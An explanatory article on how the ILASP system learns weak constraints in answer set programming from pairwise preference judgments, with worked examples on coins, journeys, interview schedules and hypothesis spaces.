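# Learning Weak Constraints from Pairwise Judgments in ILASP

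## Answer sets, weak constraints and learning from examples

ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs) is a system that learns logic programs from examples. Mark Law, Alessandra Russo and Krysia Broda built it at Imperial College London in the 2010s. One of its uses is preference learning. A person compares many pairs of situations, such as two timetables or two routes across a city, and says which is better in each pair. These judgments follow from priorities that the person may never have put into words. ILASP aims to express those priorities as a short list of ranked rules that reproduces the judgments.

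Other machine learning methods also learn preferences from pairwise judgments, usually under the name "learning to rank", and many of them use neural networks. A trained network can rank a new pair of timetables, but people can't read its parameters to find priorities they disagree with. ILASP returns a few lines of answer set programming (ASP), a logic language in which each line has an exact meaning. Reading those lines correctly takes some knowledge of ASP, because small differences in notation can change a priority completely.

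### Rules and answer sets

An ASP program describes a problem, and each of its answer sets is one possible solution. The programmer writes only the description. A general-purpose program, the solver, then finds the answer sets. Law, Russo and Broda (2017), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, the system's user manual, introduce the language with three coins:

```
coin(1..3).
1 { heads(C); tails(C) } 1 :- coin(C).
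```

The first line is shorthand for three facts, `coin(1)`, `coin(2)` and `coin(3)`. In the second line, `:-` means "if", with the head of the rule on its left and the body on its right. The capital C is a variable, so the rule says that if C is a coin, exactly one of `heads(C)` and `tails(C)` holds. Before solving, the solver grounds the program by replacing C with each coin, which turns the second line into three rules. The program doesn't determine how any coin lands, so it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 answer sets, one for each combination of heads and tails.

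The second line is a choice rule, and the numbers around the braces are its bounds. A normal rule has a single atom (a basic statement such as `heads(1)`) as its head, and the head must hold if everything in the body holds. The body may contain `not`, which means "negation as failure", so `not raining` holds whenever `raining` is absent from the answer set. *Logic-based Learning of Answer Set Programs*, a set of lecture slides by Law and Russo, gives the one-line program `go_out :- not raining.` as an example. Its only answer set contains `go_out`, because `raining` is absent. If the fact `raining` is added, `not raining` no longer holds and the answer set no longer contains `go_out`.

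A hard constraint is a rule with no head that forbids any answer set in which its body holds. Adding `:- heads(1).` to the coin program reduces the number of answer sets from eight to four. Programs often combine choice rules with hard constraints. For a four-by-four Sudoku, a choice rule puts one number from 1 to 4 in each of the sixteen cells, which allows over four billion grids. Three hard constraints then eliminate every grid that repeats a number in a row, a column or a block.

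The exact definition of an answer set has to deal with `not`, since a program can contain rules that depend on each other's failure. Take a single coin and two normal rules:

```
heads :- not tails.
tails :- not heads.
```

The test for a candidate set deletes every rule whose body negates an atom in the candidate, then removes the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules. The candidate is an answer set if it is the smallest set of atoms that satisfies what is left. For the candidate {heads}, the second rule is deleted because its body contains `not heads`, and the first becomes the fact `heads`. The smallest set satisfying that fact is {heads}, so the candidate passes, and {tails} passes in the same way. The set {heads, tails} satisfies both original rules but fails the test, because both rules are deleted and the smallest set satisfying no rules is the empty set. The empty set also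 fails, because both rules then remain as facts. The program therefore has two answer sets, one for each outcome of the coin toss. *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2015) adds two steps to the test to cover choice rules and hard constraints.

### Weak constraints

These three kinds of rule sort situations into possible and impossible. That is too coarse for preferences, since the worse of two timetables is still a timetable. ASP handles preferences with a fourth kind of rule, the weak constraint, which leaves the answer sets as they are and puts them in order. Its general form is:

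```
:~ b1, ..., bn. [w@l, t1, ..., tm]
```

The body `b1, ..., bn` is the condition. The weight `w` is the penalty for meeting it, the priority level `l` is the penalty's rank, and the terms `t1, ..., tm` determine how many times the penalty is counted. *ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (Calimeri, Faber and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard that solvers in the ASP Competition have followed since 2013. Under this standard, a weak constraint with no stated level has level 0. *2-ASP(Q) programs with weak constraints* (2026) still uses the same four parts.

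The meaning comes in three steps. First, ground the program and take one answer set A. For every grounded weak constraint whose body holds in A, write down the tuple (w, l, t1, ..., tm). These tuples form a set, which Law and colleagues write as weak(P, A) for a program P, and since it is a set, a tuple that turns up twice counts once. Second, add up the weights at each level:

cost(A, l) = Σ w, over all distinct tuples (w, l, t1, ..., tm) in weak(P, A)

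Third, compare two answer sets level by level. Higher level numbers come first, and the lower sum wins at the first level where the sums differ. Formally, A₁ dominates A₂ if there is a level l such that

cost(A₁, l) < cost(A₂, l), and cost(A₁, m) = cost(A₂, m) for every m > l.

An answer set is optimal if no other answer set dominates it. Two answer sets are equally good if all their sums are equal. Weak constraints therefore always give a complete ranking, possibly with ties. They cannot express a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even if a person's judgments form one.

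The 2017 manual adds two weak constraints to the coin program:

```
:~ heads(C). [1@2, C]
:~ tails(C). [1@1, C]
```

Three tails has a penalty of 0 at level 2 and 3 at level 1, while three heads has a penalty of 3 at level 2 and 0 at level 1. Level 2 is compared first, so three tails is the only optimal answer set, even though the totals are equal. Deleting the second constraint, at level 1, would not change any comparison, because two answer sets that tie on heads also tie on tails.

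A more lifelike case comes from a tutorial by Law, Russo and Broda, in *Logic-based Learning of Answer Set Programs*. A traveller chooses between journeys, each made up of legs on foot or by bus, and every leg has a distance and a crime rating for the area. With the names shortened, three weak constraints give the traveller's priorities:

```
:~ on_foot(L), crime(L, R), R > 4. [1@3, L]
:~ by_bus(L). [1@2, L]
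:~ on_foot(L), metres(L, D). [D@1, L]
```

The first penalises each walk through an area with a crime rating above 4, and the second penalises each bus. In the third the weight is itself a variable, the length of the leg, so the sum at level 1 is the total walking distance. The four journeys in the tutorial come out like this:

| Journey | Legs (crime rating) | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 | Rank |
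|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | walk 500 m (2), bus 3,000 m (4) | 0 | 1 | 500 | 1st |
| D | bus 2,000 m (5), walk 2,000 m (1) | 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 2nd |
| C | bus 400 m (2), bus 3,000 m (4) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3rd |
| B | bus 4,000 m (2), walk 1,000 m (5) | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 4th |

Journey D beats journey C because it needs one bus fewer, even though it involves two kilometres of walking and C involves none. D would still win if the walk were forty kilometres, because no gain at a lower level can make up for a loss at a higher one. Some travellers would take a second bus to avoid a long enough walk. To represent that preference, both constraints must be at the same level, with weights that set how much walking is equivalent to one bus. If the bus constraint moved down to level 1 with a weight of 1,500, each bus would count as much as 1,500 metres of walking. Journey D would then have a total penalty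 of 3,500 and journey C 3,000, so C would be preferred.

Weights can also be negative, which makes them rewards. In another example from the manual, a person may own any combination of a dog, a cat and a fish, where the dog eats the cat and the cat eats the fish. A weight of 1 at level 2 penalises each pair of owned animals in which one eats the other, and a weight of −1 at level 1 rewards each animal owned. Owning the dog and the fish is optimal, with a total of 0 at level 2 and −2 at level 1. Owning all three gives a larger reward at level 1, −3, but incurs a penalty of 2 at level 2, which takes priority over level 1.

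### How the terms change a priority

The terms at the end of the bracket look like bookkeeping, but they can change what a weak constraint means. Law and colleagues show this in their 2015 paper with a small interview schedule, two slots on Monday and two on Tuesday, any of which an academic may or may not take:

```
slot(m,1). slot(m,2). slot(t,1). slot(t,2).
0 { assign(D,S) } 1 :- slot(D,S).
```

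D stands for the day and S for the slot. There are sixteen answer sets, from the empty schedule to the full one. Now take one condition, `assign(D,S)`, with one weight and one level, and vary only the terms:

```
W1   :~ assign(D,S). [1@1]
W2   :~ assign(D,S). [1@1, D]
W3   :~ assign(D,S). [1@1, D, S]
```

With both Monday slots taken, the body holds twice in each case. Under W1 both instances produce the tuple (1, 1), which counts once, for a cost of 1. Under W2 both produce (1, 1, m), again a single tuple and a cost of 1. Under W3 they produce (1, 1, m, 1) and (1, 1, m, 2), which differ, so the cost is 2. The same reckoning for other schedules gives:

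| Slots taken | W1 | W2 | W3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One on Monday | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two on Monday | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One on Monday, one on Tuesday | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All four | 1 | 2 | 4 |

All three constraints rank the empty schedule first. W1 treats all other schedules as equally bad, W2 counts the days used, and W3 counts the slots used. W2 fits an academic who dislikes coming in to the office but cares little how many interviews they have that day. It ranks two interviews on Monday above one on each of two days, whereas W1 and W3 rank these schedules equally. The constraints differ only in the bracket, so anyone who reads only the condition will mistake three different preferences for one.

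Weak constraints are easy to get wrong because identical tuples count only once. If the walking constraint in the journey example ended in `[D@1]`, with no terms, two walks of 500 metres would both produce the tuple (500, 1) and add a total penalty of 500 instead of 1,000. Tuples from different weak constraints can also coincide, because a tuple doesn't include the rule it came from. If two unrelated weak constraints both ended in `[1@1, D]`, a day that met both conditions would be penalised only once.

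ILASP avoids this second problem. According to the 2017 manual by Law and colleagues, when ILASP generates candidate weak constraints, it lists every term in the body and adds a number unique to the constraint. Learned constraints are therefore of the W3 kind by default, and a user who wants W2 among the candidates has to write it by hand. Alternatively, the user can first define a new predicate, such as `used(D) :- assign(D,S).`, and let ILASP penalise `used(D)`. This counts each day once, however many interviews it holds.

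### Learning programs from examples

ILASP belongs to a branch of machine learning called inductive logic programming, in which a learning task has three parts. The background knowledge is a logic program containing what the user already knows, such as which slots exist. The examples specify what the finished program should and should not produce. The hypothesis space contains all the rules that the user allows the learner to use. The learner searches this space for a hypothesis, a set of rules that accounts for the examples when combined with the background knowledge. Usually many hypotheses account for the examples, and ILASP, like many other systems, prefers the shortest, measured by the number of conditions and conclusions in its rules.

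Most early systems learned programs whose output is a yes or no to a single question, so their examples were single statements labelled true or false. The output of an ASP program is a collection of answer sets, so each ILASP example is a partial interpretation, an incomplete description of an answer set that lists some facts that must hold and some that must not. A positive example requires at least one answer set to fit the description, and a negative example requires that none do.

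Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, return to three coins to show how this works. The background knowledge contains only the fact that there are three coins, c1, c2 and c3. Somebody tosses them twice and sees heads, tails, heads and then heads, heads, tails. With these two observations as positive examples, ILASP learns:

```
heads(V1) :- coin(V1), not tails(V1).
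tails(V1) :- coin(V1), not heads(V1).
```

Every coin lands heads or tails. Either observation alone would have led ILASP to a shorter list of three facts repeating what happened. The two together rule out such a list, so the general rules become the shortest explanation, even though c1 has not yet shown tails. If the observer becomes convinced that c1 never will, they can express this with a negative example containing `tails(c1)`, and ILASP adds the fact `heads(c1)`.

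ILASP will never return a weak constraint if it is given only positive and negative examples. Suppose a hypothesis H covers all the examples and contains a weak constraint W. Removing W leaves the answer sets unchanged, because weak constraints don't affect which answer sets exist. Every positive example still has an answer set that fits it, and every negative example still has none. The reduced hypothesis therefore covers the same examples and is shorter, so H was not the shortest hypothesis. Law and colleagues make this argument in the 2015 paper. It holds for any weak constraint and any number of examples, so collecting more examples of these kinds doesn't help.

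Dropping the preference for short hypotheses would not help either. The learner could then return W, but it could equally well return W with its weight reversed, or a quite different weak constraint, because all of these would fit the examples perfectly. Positive and negative examples specify only which situations are possible, so they contain no information about which possible situation is better.

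Learning hard constraints posed a similar problem earlier. Several older learners required only that the examples hold in at least one answer set of the learned program. Removing a hard constraint can add answer sets but never removes one, so the examples still hold without the constraint, and the learner chooses the shorter program that omits it. For example, any number of valid 4×4 Sudoku boards are compatible with a rule that lets each cell hold anything from no numbers to all four. Negative examples solved this problem by marking invalid boards as ones that must never appear, so the learner has to keep constraints that exclude them. They don't help with learning weak constraints, because a less preferred timetable is still allowed to appear.

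Earlier work in inductive logic programming used the systems TILDE and Aleph to learn preferences as ratings such as good, poor and bad. Law and colleagues object that these ratings are too coarse for finding a best solution, because many options may be rated "good" even though some are better than others. A finer scale would reduce ties, but people may find it harder to rate options consistently on that scale than to compare two of them.

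ILASP could not learn preferences at first. The first three versions of the system date from Law's doctoral work at Imperial College, according to ILASP, the company Law later founded to apply and extend this research. Law's thesis, *Inductive learning of answer set programs*, followed in 2018. The first published version was a prototype, which Law, Russo and Broda presented in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* at a conference in Madeira in September 2014. It could learn normal rules, choice rules and hard constraints, and its main demonstration was a planning problem in which an agent learned how to move through its surroundings. The 2015 paper added weak constraints and the ordering examples needed to learn them. An ordering example is a statement that one partially described situation is better than another.

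## Writing a judgment as an ordering example

The user gives ILASP a judgment such as "journey a is better than journey b" by describing each journey and then adding a line that compares the two. The descriptions are positive examples, which ILASP already accepted before it could learn preferences, so only the comparison line is new.

### Describing the two situations

A description can have two parts, a partial interpretation and a context. Formally, a partial interpretation e is a pair of sets of atoms, the inclusions e_inc and the exclusions e_exc. An answer set A extends e, meaning that it fits the description, if

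e_inc ⊆ A and e_exc ∩ A = ∅.

Atoms in neither set may be true or false, so a user can leave out what they don't know. *Partial Interpretations*, part of ILASP's documentation, suggests doing this for a coin nobody has looked at. In the interview example with two slots on Monday and two on Tuesday, a description that includes `assign(m,1)` and excludes `assign(t,1)` fits four of the sixteen possible schedules.

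The context is a set of facts or rules that ILASP adds to the program for one example only. Law, Russo and Broda introduced contexts in *Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Context Dependent Examples* (2016) because nobody could list every possible journey in the background knowledge. In their simulation, the length of a leg alone could take 20,000 values. With contexts, the learner needs only the journeys that somebody has judged.

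A small example from the same paper shows why contexts have to stay separate. A person goes out one day and stays in on another, when it is raining. The first example has the inclusion `go_out` and an empty context, and the second has the exclusion `go_out` and the context `raining.` The learner may use two rules, `go_out :- raining.` and `go_out :- not raining.` The second rule alone accounts for both days. If the user moved `raining` into the background knowledge, it would rain on both days, and no combination of the two rules could produce both outcomes.

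A context may contain any rules except weak constraints. If each context had its own weak constraints, it would be unclear which ones should decide the comparison.

When people compare complete options, the context can hold the whole description. ILASP's *Ordering Examples*, another page of the documentation, encodes journey a as six facts, grouped here by attribute:

```
#pos(eg_a, {}, {}, {
  leg_distance(1, 500).    leg_distance(2, 3000).
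  leg_mode(1, walk).       leg_mode(2, bus).
  leg_crime_rating(1, 2).  leg_crime_rating(2, 4).
}).
```

The name `eg_a` lets other lines refer to the example. The two empty sets are the inclusions and exclusions, and the last pair of braces holds the context. An empty partial interpretation fits every answer set, but the six facts in the context have only one answer set, so `eg_a` stands for exactly one journey.

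### Stating the verdict

With four journeys described in this way, the documentation gives two judgments:

```
#brave_ordering(eg_a, eg_b, <).
#brave_ordering(eg_c, eg_d, =).
```

The first line means that journey a is better than journey b, and the second that c and d are equally good. The sign `<` is easy to read backwards. It compares penalties, so the situation on its left has the lower penalty and is preferred.

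Research on preference learning usually writes the opposite-looking symbol ≻ for "is preferred to". Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, warn readers about this clash twice but still reverse the direction in one worked example. Two orderings with `>` make the item with the highest value worse than both others, yet the commentary concludes that higher values are better. The accompanying explanation of weak constraints also gives level 1 priority over level 2, the reverse of the ASP standard. A user can catch a reversed sign by entering one obvious judgment and checking that the learned penalties agree with it.

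ILASP accepts six comparison operators. *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming*, a 2021 paper on the system's later algorithms, defines them through dominance, where A₁ is an answer set for the first situation and A₂ one for the second. The definitions in *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) amount to this:

| Operator | Condition | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| `<` | A₁ dominates A₂ | The first is better |
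| `>` | A₂ dominates A₁ | The second is better |
| `<=` | A₂ does not dominate A₁ | The first is at least as good |
| `>=` | A₁ does not dominate A₂ | The second is at least as good |
| `=` | Neither dominates the other | They are equally good |
| `!=` | One dominates the other | They are not equally good |

Older task files may omit the operator. In the 2017 manual by Law and colleagues, an ordering line names only the two examples and always means that the first is better. ILASP's *Noisy Examples* describes the current syntax, which also allows an identifier and an example penalty before the two examples, as in `#brave_ordering(o1@5, eg_a, eg_b, <).` Without an example penalty, the hypothesis must reproduce the judgment.

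From several orderings of this kind, ILASP learns three weak constraints. They are almost the priorities of the traveller in the earlier tutorial: level 3 counts walks through high-crime areas, level 2 counts buses, and level 1 adds up the metres walked. The crime threshold is now 3 instead of 4, and journey d now takes a bus for both legs. The penalties are:

| Journey | Legs (crime rating) | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
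|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | walk 500 m (2), bus 3,000 m (4) | 0 | 1 | 500 |
| b | bus 4,000 m (2), walk 1,000 m (5) | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| c | bus 400 m (2), bus 3,000 m (4) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| d | bus 2,000 m (5), bus 2,000 m (1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Journey a beats b at level 3, because b includes a walk through a high-crime area. Journeys c and d tie at every level. The theory therefore reproduces both judgments, and it also orders the four pairs that the two lines do not cover. Journey a beats c and d at level 2, because a uses one bus and they each use two, and c and d beat b at level 3.

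Level 1 decides none of the six comparisons. Since ILASP returns the shortest hypothesis it can find, these four journeys alone would have given no grounds for including the constraint on walking distance. That constraint depends on other orderings in the task. Other constraints, such as a simple preference for less walking, also fit the two judgments as well as the first two constraints do.

### Brave and cautious orderings

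A judgment about two fully described journeys compares one answer set with another. A partial description may fit many answer sets, so the user has to choose between a brave ordering, which requires at least one of the possible pairs to be in the stated order, and a cautious ordering, which requires all of them to be. In their lecture slides, Law and colleagues paraphrase a brave ordering as "is sometimes preferred to".

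Let P be the background knowledge combined with the hypothesis, and let the two situations have partial interpretations e₁ and e₂ and contexts C₁ and C₂. A relevant pair consists of an answer set A₁ of P ∪ C₁ that extends e₁ and an answer set A₂ of P ∪ C₂ that extends e₂. Dominance depends on the weak constraints in P. A brave ordering with `<` holds if A₁ dominates A₂ in some relevant pair, and a cautious one holds if it does so in all of them.

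The 2016 paper by Law and colleagues illustrates the difference between brave and cautious orderings with two coins. One context forces the coins to match, and the other forces them to differ. Both partial interpretations are empty, and a weak constraint adds a penalty of 1 for each tail. Two heads have a penalty of 0, either mixed result has 1, and two tails have 2. "Matching is better than differing" holds bravely because two heads have a lower penalty than a mixed result, but it fails cautiously because two tails have a higher one. For the latter reason, the opposite judgment, "differing is better than matching", also holds bravely. A user can therefore enter two opposite brave orderings without contradicting themselves.

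A cautious ordering tells the learner much more, as a second example shows, from the 2015 paper by Law and colleagues. It returns to the interview schedule and its three weak constraints, where W1 charges for using any slot at all, W2 for each day used and W3 for each slot used. The first description has both Monday slots taken and both Tuesday slots free, which fits one schedule. The second has the first slot on each day taken and leaves the others open, which fits four. The judgment is that the first is better:

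| Constraint | Cost of the first | Costs of the second | Holds bravely | Holds cautiously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | No | No |
| W2 | 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Yes | Yes |
| W3 | 2 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | Yes | No |

The brave version rules out only W1. The cautious version also rules out W3, which leaves the academic who dislikes coming in to the office.

A single cautious ordering can cover thousands of pairs of timetables. The 2017 manual has a timetable with nine optional slots, three of which are for a course the academic wants to avoid. One description leaves these three slots free, fills three others and leaves the remaining three unspecified, so it fits 8 timetables. Another specifies only that the academic takes the first Monday slot, which is for the unwanted course, so it fits 256. A cautious ordering between them covers 8 × 256 = 2,048 pairs. The learned theory orders them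 all correctly because its top priority is to avoid that course.

Whether to use a cautious or a brave ordering for incomplete descriptions depends on what the person judged. Someone who says "I'd rather have both interviews on Monday, whatever else is on the timetable" has judged the descriptions themselves, so a cautious ordering fits. If they compared two particular timetables and the record keeps only part of each, a brave ordering is safer, because their preference may have depended on the missing part. But a brave ordering captures little of the judgment, since any one suitable pair satisfies it, including a pair the person never saw. Recording both timetables in full would avoid the problem.

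Sometimes a cautious ordering is impossible. In the manual's example about pets, the owner's favourite situation is having a dog and a fish but no cat. The manual uses a brave ordering to compare this with "a fish but no cat". That description also fits the favourite, and nothing can be strictly better than itself, so no set of weak constraints could satisfy a cautious ordering. The favourite does not fit "a dog but no fish", and the manual uses a cautious ordering for that comparison.

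If each context leads to exactly one answer set, there is only one pair to check, so the two kinds of ordering are equivalent. This is true of the journeys, so the word `brave` in their ordering lines does not affect the result. FastLOAS, a related system for a narrower version of the task, assumes a single answer set for every example and, according to FastLAS's *FastLOAS*, supports only brave orderings.

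### The learning task

Law and colleagues call the whole problem Learning from Ordered Answer Sets. In the version with contexts, a task consists of background knowledge B, a hypothesis space S, positive examples E⁺, negative examples E⁻, brave orderings Oᵇ and cautious orderings Oᶜ. A hypothesis H solves the task if it meets five conditions:

1. H uses only rules from the hypothesis space, so H ⊆ S.
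2. For every positive example with partial interpretation e and context C, at least one answer set of B ∪ C ∪ H extends e.
3. For every negative example, no answer set of B ∪ C ∪ H extends e.
4. Every brave ordering in Oᵇ holds for at least one relevant pair.
5. Every cautious ordering in Oᶜ holds for all relevant pairs.

Both situations in an ordering must also be positive examples. Law and colleagues adopted this restriction because they saw no reason to respect an ordering that no pair of answer sets fits. Without it, a hypothesis containing hard constraints could satisfy a cautious ordering by eliminating every answer set that fits one of the descriptions, leaving no pairs to compare. Condition 2 prevents this by guaranteeing at least one pair, so a hypothesis that respects an ordering cautiously also respects it bravely.

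The task is much simpler if the user wants to learn only preferences. For the journeys, B is empty and there are no negative examples or cautious orderings. Each context already supplies the answer set that condition 2 requires, and weak constraints can't remove it. The learner only has to find weak constraints in S that satisfy the brave orderings. The five conditions don't allow for mistaken judgments, so later versions of the task add example penalties.

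### Collecting the judgments

The user has to decide which attributes to record before asking anyone to compare situations. ILASP can't learn that a traveller avoids crowded buses if no context mentions crowding. Circumstances can matter as much as the options. According to ILASP's *User Preference Learning*, adding the weather to each example lets the system learn that walking distance becomes the top priority when it rains. It can also learn that a traveller avoids high-crime areas only after dark. Both journeys in a comparison need the same weather in their contexts, and a journey that someone judges in sun and in rain needs two examples.

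People also need a way to answer "no difference". If every judgment is strict, the learner has no examples of ties and may choose priorities that separate options the person regards as equal. Law and colleagues had this problem with their simulated journeys in 2016, where the learned theories often failed to predict ties, so they added equality orderings to ILASP, and accuracy rose. An interview that forces a choice also produces strict orderings from people who have no preference.

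A journey planner can record which journey a user picks and pair it with each rejected one, so a choice among ten journeys gives nine orderings without extra questions. These orderings don't show how the rejected journeys compare with each other, and they can't reveal an inconsistency within that choice because the same journey is preferred in every ordering.

Asking about every pair of n options gives n(n − 1)/2 judgments. The car data in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (2018) come from 60 people who each compared every pair of ten cars, which makes 45 orderings per person. The planner's method needs only a single choice, but comparing all pairs can reveal contradictions, and some participants' judgments did form cycles.

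If someone ranks ten fully described options without ties, a learner that must reproduce every judgment needs only the nine orderings between neighbours. Dominance is transitive, so any weak constraints that satisfy those nine also satisfy the other 36. Nine orderings are enough only because a ranking assumes the person's judgments are consistent, which asking about all 45 pairs would test.

ILASP has no operator for the answer "I cannot say". Fossemò and colleagues have an "uncertain" class for pairs of recipes whose order is unclear, and they encode it as `=`. In ILASP, `=` means that the penalties are equal at every level, which is a much stronger claim than being unsure. Suppose the traveller can't decide between journeys c and d, which cover 3,400 and 4,000 metres by bus. Encoding this as `=` counts against any theory in which a shorter bus ride is better, unless another penalty cancels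 the difference. But the traveller may in fact prefer shorter bus rides and be unsure only because the crime ratings also differ.

The operator `!=` is no better, since it asserts that one of the two journeys is preferable. If the traveller is sure that c is at least as good as d, `<=` records this without claiming a tie. Otherwise it is safer to leave the pair out. The learned theory will still rank c and d or treat them as equal, because weak constraints can't leave two answer sets uncompared.

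## Choosing which priorities can be learned

ILASP can return only weak constraints from a hypothesis space that the user fixes before the search starts. This choice can shape the result as much as the judgments do. If the space is too small, it may not contain the person's real priorities. ILASP then finds nothing, or it returns other priorities that happen to reproduce the same judgments. A larger space takes longer to search and contains more wrong theories that fit the judgments.

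### Mode declarations

The user can write out each candidate by hand, with its length in front:

```
1 ~ :~ assign(D,S). [1@1, D]
```

This is the constraint from the interview example that counts the days used. Its length is 1 because it has one condition. Most tasks need too many candidates for this, so users normally describe them with mode declarations and let ILASP generate the list. The following set, adapted from an example by Fossemò and colleagues, lets ILASP learn how price affects someone's preferences:

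```
#modeo(1, value(const(attr), var(num))).
#constant(attr, price).
#weight(1).
#weight(-1).
#weight(num).
#maxp(2).
```

The `#modeo` line gives a condition that may appear in the body of a weak constraint. Its first argument, the recall, is the number of times the condition may appear in one constraint. The placeholder `const(attr)` stands for any constant listed under the type `attr`, here only `price`, and `var(num)` stands for a variable of type `num`. A `#weight` line allows either an integer or a type. If it names a type, any variable of that type in the body can serve as the weight, with a plus or a minus sign. The last line allows levels 1 and 2. Four weights and two levels give eight constraints, shown here without the identifying numbers that ILASP adds:

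```
:~ value(price,V). [1@1, V]     :~ value(price,V). [1@2, V]
:~ value(price,V). [-1@1, V]    :~ value(price,V). [-1@2, V]
:~ value(price,V). [V@1, V]     :~ value(price,V). [V@2, V]
:~ value(price,V). [-V@1, V]    :~ value(price,V). [-V@2, V]
```

If every item has exactly one price, the four constraints with a weight of 1 or −1 add the same amount to every item, so they can't rank one item above another. The other four express only two preferences, for lower prices (weight V) and for higher prices (weight −V), each at either priority level.

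Other settings keep the list short. ILASP also generates the negation of each condition unless the declaration ends with the option `positive`. In the pets example from the manual by Law and colleagues, half of the 12 possible bodies contain a `not`. `#maxv` limits the number of different variables in a rule, and the command-line option `-ml` limits the number of conditions in a body. `#max_penalty` limits the length of the whole hypothesis. Its default in the manual is 15, so ILASP would not return six priorities with three conditions each unless the user raised the limit. The option `-s` prints the complete list, which the user can then edit.

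The journey experiments by Law and colleagues show what such limits leave out. With shorter names, the declaration was:

```
#modeo(1, mode(var(leg), const(transport)), (positive)).
#modeo(1, metres(var(leg), var(distance)), (positive)).
#modeo(1, crime(var(leg), var(rating)), (positive)).
#modeo(1, var(rating) > const(rating)).
#weight(1).
#weight(distance).
#maxp(3).
#maxv(2).
```

Further lines listed four means of transport (walking, bus, bicycle and car) and four crime thresholds, from 1 to 4. A body could have at most three conditions, and the weight was either 1 or the length of the leg. These choices account for all 117 candidate rules:

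| What the body says about a leg | Bodies | Weights | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its means of transport | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Its distance | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Transport and distance | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| That it has a crime rating | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Transport, and that it has a crime rating | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| A crime rating above a threshold | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Transport, and a crime rating above a threshold | 16 | 1 | 16 |
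| **Total** | 34 | | 39 |

With three priority levels, the space contains 3 × 39 = 117 rules. It includes a penalty for each walk through a high-crime area, but not one for each metre walked there, which would need four conditions and three variables (the leg, its rating and its distance). No rule in the space can relate two legs, so ILASP couldn't learn that a traveller dislikes changing from a bus to a car.

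### How the space grows

A hypothesis is a set of rules, so the number of hypotheses grows much faster than the number of rules. With n candidate rules, the number of hypotheses containing at most k of them is

N(n, k) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + ... + C(n, k),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i rules from n. For interview scheduling, Law and colleagues allowed three kinds of condition: that the academic has a slot, that a slot is for a certain course, and that two days or two slots differ. With weights of 1 and −1 and two levels, this gave 184 rules after they had removed equivalent ones. There are 1,038,405 hypotheses of up to three rules, and about 2.5 × 10⁵⁵ if a hypothesis may contain any number.

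Allowing only positive weights halves the list to 92 rules and cuts the number of hypotheses of up to three rules to 129,859, an eighth of the original figure. Adding a third level to the original list would lengthen it to 276 rules and raise the number of hypotheses to 3,504,327. Running time also rises with the size of the space, so the user has good reason to leave out anything that seems unnecessary.

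But leaving out the right constraint can produce a misleading result. The scheduling task in the manual by Law and colleagues has 64 candidate rules, none of which counts the days used. ILASP learns that the academic's top priority is to avoid one of the two courses, followed by this constraint (without its identifying number):

```
:~ assigned(V0,V1), assigned(V2,V3), V0 != V2. [1@1, V0, V1, V2, V3]
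```

It penalises every pair of slots on different days, and counts each pair twice because either slot can come first. The penalty can be higher for a timetable with fewer days, although a reader could easily take it for a wish to come in on as few days as possible. One interview on each of three days has a penalty of 6, while three interviews on each of two days have a penalty of 18. If these timetables tie on the first priority, the theory ranks the three-day one higher, but an academic who wanted fewer days would choose the other. To let ILASP learn a preference for fewer days, the user could add the day-counting constraint to the space by hand, or define a predicate for days used and declare it in a `#modeo` line.

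### What weak constraints can express

A body with several conditions gives a conditional priority. For one participant in the car study, Law and colleagues report a learned constraint that rewards automatic sedans:

```
:~ body(1), transmission(2). [-1@3]
```

A manual sedan doesn't earn the reward, and neither does an automatic SUV. Conditions about circumstances, such as rain, work in the same way.

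Conditional penalties can have side effects, however. One participant's theory in a study of sushi preferences ended with these two constraints, where `minor_group(1)` means akami, a group of red fish:

```
:~ value(oil,V), minor_group(1). [V@2, V]
:~ value(oil,V). [-V@1, V]
```

Law and colleagues read them as a preference for less oily akami and for other sushi that is as oily as possible. The first constraint also ranks akami against other sushi, because any akami with an oiliness above zero has a penalty at level 2 and other sushi has none. Such akami therefore ranks below any other sushi that ties with it at the higher levels. A weak constraint can't apply only when both pieces are akami, because it penalizes each piece without reference to the other.

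Penalties at the same level add up, and a quantity can serve as a weight, as walking distance did in the tutorial, which reduces the number of examples needed. Law and colleagues contrast this with conditional preference networks (CP-nets), which list the preferred values of each attribute, all else being equal. Learning a CP-net for a distance that can be 1, 2, 3 or 4 takes at least three examples, one for each pair of neighbouring values, and more as the range grows. The weak constraint `:~ distance(D). [D@1]` covers every distance, and ILASP can learn it from a few examples.

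When a quantity such as distance is used as a weight, every extra metre counts the same. To model a traveller who finds the second kilometre of a walk worse than the first, the user would have to calculate a suitable quantity in the background knowledge, such as the square of the distance, and allow that as a weight.

### Why every result is a complete ranking

However the user sets up the space, any set of weak constraints ranks all situations from best to worst, possibly with ties. Let the levels be l₁ > l₂ > ... > lₖ, and write the costs of an answer set A as a list of integers:

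c(A) = (cost(A, l₁), cost(A, l₂), ..., cost(A, lₖ)).

A dominates B if A has the smaller number at the first position where their lists differ.

The ordering of answer sets is complete. If c(A) = c(B), then A and B are equally good. Otherwise, one list has the smaller integer at the first position where they differ, so exactly one of the answer sets dominates the other.

Dominance is transitive. Suppose A dominates B, with their first difference at position i, and B dominates C, with theirs at position j. Let m be the smaller of i and j. All three lists agree before position m. At position m, A's number is no larger than B's and B's is no larger than C's, and at least one of these inequalities is strict. A's number is therefore smaller than C's, so A dominates C. Ties are also transitive, because two lists tie only when they are identical.

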